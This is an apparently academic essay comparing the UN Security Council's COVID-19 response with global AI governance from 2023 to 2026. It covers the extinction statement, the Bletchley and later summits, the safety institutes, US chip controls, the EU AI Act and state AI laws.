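On 23 March, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global ceasefire so that countries at war could fight the virus. By early April, armed groups in almost a dozen countries had responded positively, according to International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020). No Council member opposed the idea in principle, but Russia, Britain and the United States insisted on an exception for operations against terrorists.

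The dispute was about blame. The United States first wanted the text to use the term "Wuhan virus", and after President Trump suspended payments to WHO in April, it refused any mention of the organization. China wanted no criticism of how it had handled the outbreak and saw a chance to embarrass the United States over WHO. In May, diplomats from both countries were ready to accept an indirect reference to WHO, but Washington rejected it.

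Some members wanted to call a vote anyway to see whether either country would use its veto. France and Tunisia, which were leading the negotiations, decided against it. Pavone argues that they could have gone ahead because the veto doesn't apply to recommendations. But permanent members have repeatedly vetoed recommendations to admit new UN members.

The final text avoided the dispute over naming WHO by citing an earlier General Assembly resolution that mentioned it. The United States had kept the name out, and China's ambassador could still say that the Council had recognized WHO's central role, as Belt and Road Portal's *Security Council resolution on COVID-19 is victory of multilateralism* reports. The members voted by letter because of the pandemic, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020). Tunisia had originally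 proposed cooperation on training medics and developing a vaccine, but most members thought this went beyond the Council's business. The resolution dealt mainly with the ceasefire and the work of UN missions.

A month later, International Crisis Group judged the resolution's practical effects "all but nil". Only one armed group, Colombia's National Liberation Army, had cited the resolution in offering a truce, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. Many of the groups that had welcomed Guterres's appeal in the spring were fighting again. In September, Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

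The United States and China are not to blame for all of this. Wars have their own causes, and a prompt resolution might have achieved little more. International Crisis Group also notes that the Council had few useful tools against COVID-19. During the Ebola outbreak in 2014, it could draw on peacekeepers in Liberia and UN agencies in Guinea and Sierra Leone, but the UN had little or no such presence in Italy or Iran, where COVID-19 spread early.

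Still, the comparison with Ebola supports Sears's emphasis on great-power consensus. The same two governments had cooperated against Ebola, which killed thousands, but quarrelled over COVID-19, which had killed half a million people by the time of the vote. Cooperation was easier in 2014 because the epidemic was mostly confined to three poor countries and neither government could blame the other for it. In 2020 both had to explain outbreaks at home to their citizens.

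Governments took exceptional measures against COVID-19, but mostly to protect their own populations. They closed borders, restricted exports of medical supplies and confined people to their homes. The United States spent more than $10 billion on Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop and buy vaccines, which helped produce the first doses within a year. Meanwhile, WHO and two vaccine organizations set up COVAX, a scheme to share doses between countries, without waiting for the Council.

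In February 2021, a month after President Biden took office, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2565, which called for fairer access to vaccines and for ceasefires so that health workers could deliver them. Relations in the Council had improved enough to agree on a broader text. But rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply, and by the end of the year COVAX had delivered fewer than half of the two billion doses it had planned. Pavone thinks the Council's first COVID-19 resolution would have been stronger if it had called the pandemic a threat to peace and threatened measures against those who kept fighting. When the Council used that wording for Ebola, though, American troops and money were already on the way. In 2020, no major power was organizing a comparable global effort for the Council to support.

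## AI as a risk to all humanity, 2023–2024

Britain tried to organize a global effort on AI in 2023. Over the next year and a half, scientists, company executives and almost every government endorsed a warning or promise about the technology. The United States and China both signed one of these declarations, although they had spent the spring of 2020 arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization.

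### Who warned of what

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors at Chinese universities. No leader of Meta signed the statement.

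The *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, warned that humanity was in danger but committed its signatories to nothing. An open letter in March had asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none of them did. The May statement declared a more modest aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. That aim is sensible in an assurance game, where each party will cooperate if it expects the others to.

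On 18 July 2023, Britain chaired the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI as that month's president. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from the monitoring group Security Council Report, describes the meeting as part of a wider British campaign. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told members that AI carried a risk of human extinction and suggested they set up a working group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments not to leave AI to companies like his own, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*.

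Most of the diplomats talked about disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons instead. China's Zhang Jun wanted humankind to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". In the same speech he accused certain developed countries of obstructing other countries' technology. Brazil's ambassador warned members not to "overly securitize the topic" and preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat.

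Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy went further, according to the UN Security Council's record, calling attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and opposing any supranational body to oversee it. He had asked a chatbot about the question and said its answer supported his view, but the answer he read out listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible dangers.

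The Council made no finding and took no decision. Security Council Report had written two weeks earlier that it expected no outcome.

Britain then invited governments to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States and China, but not Russia. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control of the most capable models, but did not mention extinction or specify who would be harmed.

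The governments resolved to cooperate more, to support a network of scientific research on safety, and to meet again in 2024, but they kept wide discretion over how to act. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in total and allows each country to follow its own approach.

The next day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and several AI companies had a more practical discussion about how governments could help test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

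Scientists made much stronger demands at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In October 2023, 19 people from China, the West and elsewhere signed a statement at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces it. The signatories thought AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They wanted governments to make developers register powerful models and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed agreed red lines. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

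The group drew up its red lines in Beijing in March 2024. The red lines would prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from the organizers. In Venice that September, they called for an international body to coordinate national safety authorities and for research into how to verify compliance, as Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Neither the red lines nor the Venice proposals were binding on any government or company.

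The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024 without a vote. The United States had proposed it, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to develop AI, which the United States co-sponsored. Bloomberg (2024) called the second resolution largely symbolic and part of a "tug of war" between Beijing and Washington. Both resolutions were non-binding and mainly concerned development. The danger that received most attention was that poor countries would be left behind. This is closer to an international version of the economic frame than to a warning about human survival.

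The declarations became milder as more governments joined. Nineteen scientists called for compulsory shutdowns, but the whole UN membership could agree on little beyond the benefits of safe and widely shared AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that US scientific and technical organizations were also more inclined than US government agencies to describe AI as a danger to humanity.

### What came of the declarations

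Describing AI as a risk to all humanity attracted attention. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, repeated the sentence about extinction risk at the UN in September 2023. The following January, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at Davos of an "existential threat" from AI that companies were developing without guardrails. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites both speeches as signs that politicians were beginning to recognise the danger, but says that regulation had not kept pace.

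Treating AI as a risk to all humanity also produced new institutions. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up their own in 2024. Their technical staff test whether models can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Britain's institute began with £100 million, while the American one initially received about $10 million from Congress, although most of the leading AI companies were American.

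In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not a member, but it took part in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific evidence review that governments had commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and 30 countries nominated experts to its advisory panel.

| Product | Outcome level | Legally binding? | Position in late 2026 |
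|---|---|---|---|
| Summits after Bletchley | Attention | No | Further summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi, with less emphasis on safety after Seoul |
| National safety institutes | Institutions and money | No power to block a model | The British and American institutes still test models, under new names |
| Network of institutes | Institutions and money | No | Continues, also under a new name |
| International AI Safety Report | Institutions and money | No | Second full edition in February 2026, without American backing |
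| Companies' Seoul commitments | Changed conduct, in part | No | Many signatories have published safety policies; California now requires them from large developers |
| US–China talks in Geneva | Attention | No | No second round before Biden left office |
| Understanding on nuclear weapons | Possibly conduct | No | No agreed way to check it |

The clearest change in conduct came from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 of them, including Zhipu AI of China, promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would each publish a policy stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level.

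Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement, so the Seoul promise to publish one changed little for them. It probably did influence Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published their policies in early February 2025, just before the deadline. Several other signatories missed the deadline. Companies could also write their own thresholds and revise them later, so publishing a policy is weaker evidence of change than following one when that means giving something up.

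Companies also gave the institutes early access to some models. The British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The companies could have refused access, and neither institute could stop a release.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

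Presidents Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not backed by a treaty or inspections. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing. China had not previously made such a commitment in public, but it may have found this one easy to make, because a government has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war.

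The United States and China continued to compete over more valuable uses of AI. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chip sales to China on 17 October 2023, two weeks before American and Chinese officials signed the Bletchley Declaration. It tightened them again on 2 December 2024, two weeks after the meeting in Lima. American officials could believe that AI was dangerous to everyone and still want their own country to have the best AI.

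In 2023 and 2024 the United States and China went some way towards agreeing that AI was a shared danger. Sears's theory requires them to put that danger above their rivalry, and they showed little sign of doing so except on the narrow issue of nuclear command.

### Where the binding rules came from

None of the products in the table was legally binding when it was announced. Governments made some binding rules on AI in these years, but mostly on grounds other than a risk to all humanity. The reporting duties in Biden's executive order rested on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies for national defence. The EU's AI Act grew out of a product-safety proposal the European Commission published in 2021.

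The Council of Europe, which works mainly on human rights, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Druzin and his co-authors point out that neither this treaty nor the EU's AI Act deals specifically with human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to address that risk. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. If they are right, a declaration about extinction could carry some legal weight as evidence that governments knew of the danger. But lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, even in environmental law, where it is most familiar. Druzin also has a stake in the question, since he discloses that he signed the extinction statement.

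### ChatGPT and the British money

The declarations and the institutions may have had a common cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians could see what AI could do. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres said that, "like everyone here", he had been shocked and impressed by the new systems. Governments would probably have done something about AI in 2023 even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

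The dates are also a reason not to give the extinction statement too much credit. Britain published a policy paper on regulating AI on 29 March 2023. Biden met the heads of leading AI companies on 4 May, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak did the same on 24 May. Sunak's office mentioned existential threats in its account of his meeting. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May, and Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. Eight days is very little time to conceive and announce an international summit, so officials were probably already discussing one.

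But people were already describing AI as a global risk before the statement, and British spending gives some evidence that this influenced policy. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind systems like ChatGPT. Ministers presented it largely as a way to build up British capabilities and spread the use of AI through the economy. In June they appointed as its head Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

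The funding and the responsible ministry stayed the same, but the description of the problem changed, and the staff's daily work changed with it. Few other cases so clearly separate how a problem is described from the interests behind that description. Hogarth's appointment makes the cause less certain, since a new director might have changed the work however the problem was described. But ministers presumably chose him because they had come to share some of his worries.

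Sunak's own account suggests that describing AI as a risk to humanity had a limited effect on policy. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he quoted the extinction statement and announced the institute. He then said that people need not lose sleep over this risk now and that the government would not rush to regulate. The description had helped to turn an economic programme into a safety institute, but it had not led him to propose a law.

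Biden's advisers described a mixture of influences. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that demonstrations of AI had impressed and alarmed the president. Reed added that Biden grew more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. But officials have reasons to present a president as curious and concerned, and a film is unlikely to have produced a very long executive order that many agencies had helped to draft.

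Executives had met the leaders, signed the warning and briefed the Security Council, and the resulting promises were voluntary. Company lobbying explains those promises better than it explains the government laboratories that looked for dangerous abilities in the companies' products, because companies that wanted to be left alone would have had less reason to welcome the laboratories. However, testing was much cheaper for them than a licensing system, and a good result from a public institute could reassure customers.

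Governments most likely acted at all in 2023 because of ChatGPT. Describing AI as a risk to all humanity probably did more to shape what they built, a set of institutes concerned with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Without that description, Britain might have spent much the same money on getting businesses to use AI.

### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers and campaigners disliked the new emphasis. AI systems were already helping to decide who got a job or a loan and whom the police visited, and critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that warnings about future superintelligence drew attention away from the people these systems harmed. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity. They objected that it included big technology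 companies but largely excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI.

The Center for AI Safety had replied to part of this criticism in advance. It said in its press release that it was "crucial" to address harms people were already suffering, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that governments should deal with immediate and future risks together. The Bletchley Declaration also covers bias, privacy and fairness, though in one paragraph and without a plan to address them.

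Vice President Kamala Harris sided partly with the critics. In London on the first day of the summit, she asked whether losing health insurance because of a faulty algorithm is not existential for an elderly man. She announced the American safety institute on the same visit. The Biden administration could evidently address both kinds of harm, and European legislators finished the AI Act, which deals mostly with present uses, while talk of extinction was loudest. That talk may still have diverted limited resources, such as a minister's time or places at a summit, from present harms. Nobody has shown how much attention those harms would have received otherwise.

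Other critics suspected the companies' motives. A 2023 Los Angeles Times article, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy, since calling a product a threat to humanity implies that it is very powerful. Some AI scientists, including Yann LeCun of Meta and Andrew Ng, said that large firms could use such fears to get rules that smaller competitors and open-source developers could not afford to follow.

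Hinton had left Google shortly before he signed, partly to speak freely, and many signatories were academics with nothing obvious to gain. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest in the argument, because it gave its models away and stood to lose if that were restricted. None of this shows what the executives who signed were hoping for.

The AI companies' response to proposed binding rules is more informative. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. If OpenAI and Google had warned of extinction to win strict regulation that would hurt their rivals, they would have had good reason to support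 the bill. Their opposition instead fits the suspicion that executives were comfortable calling AI a global risk as long as doing so led to promises they could write themselves.

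## AI as a national security or economic matter in the United States and the European Union

Newsom signed a narrower bill in September 2025, a year after his veto, making California the first American state with a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. At the federal level, however, President Trump had revoked the reporting duties Biden had imposed, and his officials described AI as a race the United States had to win. The European Union was preparing to enforce its AI Act, but many member governments now worried that the law would hold European companies back.

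### What American documents talk about

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 texts from American government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and two news outlets, CNN and The New York Times. They counted how often their 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, but after adjusting for that, "regulation" still appeared with "risk" about three times as often as with "threat".

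Military themes took up a far larger share of a Congressional Research Service report than of the National Security Commission's report or Biden's order.

| Share of coded passages | Biden's executive order (2023) | National Security Commission on AI | Congressional Research Service (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 42.24% | not given | not given |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% | not given |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% | 43.7% |
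| Adversary | not given | 5.5% | 6.21% |

The Congressional Research Service's figure for militarization is high because it was writing about AI and national security, a subject that involves military themes. The service writes neutral briefings for members of Congress, so the figure doesn't mean that it wanted an arms race. A count like this measures what a document is about. It can show which problems officials had in mind and which vocabulary they passed on to readers, but a sentence that creates a legal duty counts the same as one in the preamble.

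Timing and a change of president also complicate the comparison between the commission and the White House. According to the article's reference list, the commission's text is its interim report of November 2019, published four years before Biden's order and three years before ChatGPT. Most of the threat language dates from Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this pattern inconclusive because some of Trump's early orders also leaned towards risk language. They do not report checking whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way.

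Policy sometimes contradicted official rhetoric. Biden's order hardly discusses military matters, but his administration had already imposed what was probably the harshest measure any government had taken against a rival's AI industry. Trump's officials talk more about beating China, but they approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to Chinese companies.

### Chip controls since 2022

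On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including computing. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed slower chips for China that fell just within the limits, so the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most capable models.

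Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia has since said that it halted its H200 shipments to China.

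The administration tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad that could legally buy American chips. As The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, a seller now needs a licence to supply a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. If the data centre's operator doesn't disclose enough about its customers, the seller must assume it needs a licence. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

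National security arguments don't explain these reversals well, because both sides made them. Opponents of the H200 sales said the chips would strengthen China's armed forces, while supporters said the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The timing suggests other causes. Huang had resigned four days before the November rule, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. He was back within two weeks, after Trump lobbied the board. Officials had known about the rental loophole long before then, and the House had already passed a bill to close it.

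Diplomacy also affected the controls. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. The national security frame made chip sales a matter for security officials, but how strict the controls were at any moment depended heavily on lobbying, scandal and the state of the trade truce.

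Throughout these changes, the chip controls placed no safety duties on American AI developers. They may slow Chinese developers and so make an American lead more likely, but they don't make any model safer.

### Trump's first orders and the Paris summit

In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump signed another that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The same sentence of the order lists human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the policy's purposes.

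The next international summit on AI took place in Paris that February. France called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own a safety summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had used stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces, as Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). European leaders competed through investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU.

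About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain's government, which had started the summits to discuss catastrophic risk, said the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

The Paris summit made public a change of direction that it probably didn't cause. Trump had already signed his orders. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned that Europe was falling behind. During the summit the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, a decision officials must have prepared beforehand.

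### The institutes under new names

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to test for demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models that autumn.

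Under the new framing, the institutes kept much of their core testing but stopped covering some social harms and started covering rivals' products. This fits Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's view that the choice of whom to protect matters less than the description of the threat and the response to it.

The American government's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Most of its roughly 90 measures would speed up data centre construction, promote exports of American AI or remove regulations. But under the plan, CAISI would also evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, and researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. At the launch, Trump said that AI brought "peril" as well as progress and that the rules for it had to be smart.

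That November, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, called the plan a high-level blueprint with gaps. Developers were still sharing information with the government voluntarily, and they would have less reason to do so as the drawbacks of openness grew. The report recommended that Congress fund CAISI properly and protect employees who report dangers, and that officials draft a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. Ten months after Trump revoked Biden's reporting duties, treating AI as a national security matter had preserved an institution for testing models but had not led to a requirement that developers submit them.

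### The AI Act as market law

The EU regulates AI much as it regulates toys and medical devices. Its treaties leave national security to each member state but give the EU wide powers over the single market. The AI Act of 2024 is therefore a single-market law, and it exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes. The EU's legal powers predate the debate over AI's dangers, and they largely determined that the EU would treat AI as an economic matter rather than a security one.

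The Act sorts AI systems by how much they could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and AI used as a safety component in a medical device. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine.

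A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Every developer must document them and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

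These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The news site Arab48 (2026) reports that officials were reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, and that the requests had also gone to Chinese firms. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

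It is too early to say whether the requests for information have made any developer more careful, and a request does not mean that a company broke the law. But the Act has an advantage over a treaty because it applies to anyone who sells in Europe, so American and Chinese developers face the same duties there without their governments having to trust each other. It has much less power over a model that a company or an army uses only in its own country.

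Worry about competitiveness has delayed other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. These duties will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the official reasons were late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up authorities. The Commission had also presented the amendments as a way to cut costs for business.

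The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on the most capable models, and it added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to 7% of turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Treating AI as an economic matter gave companies more time to comply with costly rules, but it didn't prevent a strict new rule against a harm voters could easily picture.

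### State laws and federal attempts to override them

California's law took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a policy for handling catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI, forbidding employers to use it in ways that discriminate and companies to offer therapy by chatbot without a licensed professional.

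The technology industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Abiri notes that supporters warned of losing the AI race to China without the ban. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans concerned about child safety and states' rights had joined the Democrats. The result suggests that the argument about China is not enough by itself to carry a vote.

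The effort to limit state AI laws had more success in the executive branch. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with duties much like California's. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had written the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. It then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

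Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notifying consumers. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that no court had yet ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though local businesses had been pressuring Colorado's legislators since the law passed.

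Members of Congress kept trying to write a national AI law. A June 2026 draft from two members, one from each party, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

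The arguments in this debate were mostly economic. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, though this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a debate in which the association's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules would hurt small businesses most. Fiefia replied that a three-year freeze was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

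### Did ordinary legislation produce the duties?

Most of the binding duties on AI developers still in force in late 2026 came from legislatures following their normal procedures. The two main duties that American presidents had created under security powers had both ended by then.

| Measure | Legal route | Duty on developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule (2023) | Executive order under a defence law | Report training and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
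| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Export controls | Obtain a licence to export certain model weights | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Market legislation | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's law (2025) | State legislation | Publish and follow a safety policy, report incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | State legislation | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

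Chip controls are the main exception. They are binding, rest on security powers, and have outlasted a change of president. They apply to companies that sell chips and now affect data centres, so they limit who can develop advanced AI, but they do not set rules for developing it safely.

The security route was quicker. Biden's reporting rule came 11 months after ChatGPT, whereas the EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's first proposal to enforcement. But the reporting rule lasted less than 15 months, because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders. Laws are slow to repeal for the same reasons they are slow to pass. Speed matters more if dangerous models arrive within a year or two, but over a longer period the slower laws probably protect more people.

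A law passed through ordinary procedure need not treat AI as an economic matter. California's definition of a catastrophe has little to do with growth or consumer protection. The EU's original 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added such duties in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and during the debate about extinction, while France, Germany and Italy resisted to protect their own AI companies. Much of the content of these laws seems to have come from warnings about a danger to humanity, although they gained legal force through normal legislative politics.

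The state laws support Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's view that ordinary politics can produce reporting duties. The EU Act challenges their other prediction, that registering and controlling every highly capable model would probably require securitization first. European developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, answer its questions and accept its evaluations, and the Commission can remove a dangerous model from the market. This is close to the system they described, though developers don't need permission to release a model.

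### Does talk of a race weaken safeguards?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who later founded an investment firm, made the best-known case for treating AI as a national security matter in *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to take over AI research and then improve so quickly that the first country with such systems would gain a decisive military advantage. He fears above all that China will steal the crucial model from a poorly guarded American company. He therefore wants a government project to develop such systems under strict security.

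Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly on safety grounds. He writes that the United States could spend an extra six months making its systems safe if it had a lead of one or two years, but not if its lead were only two months. He also believes researchers can solve the problem of controlling very capable AI if they get that extra time.

Aschenbrenner's critics doubt that a government would use the lead in this way. People who have won a race for national survival may not feel safe enough to stop. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb. American officials misjudged both their own arsenal and the Soviet programme in 1946, and in the late 1950s many officials and politicians believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. The objection is strong because his plan depends on the lead being both real and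 recognized.

The critics also say that he dismisses a pause too quickly. They argue that if such systems need a huge government project to pay for them, governments could delay the danger by not starting one. This argument now looks weak, since Egan and colleagues cite expectations that four American companies would invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025 alone, without any such project.

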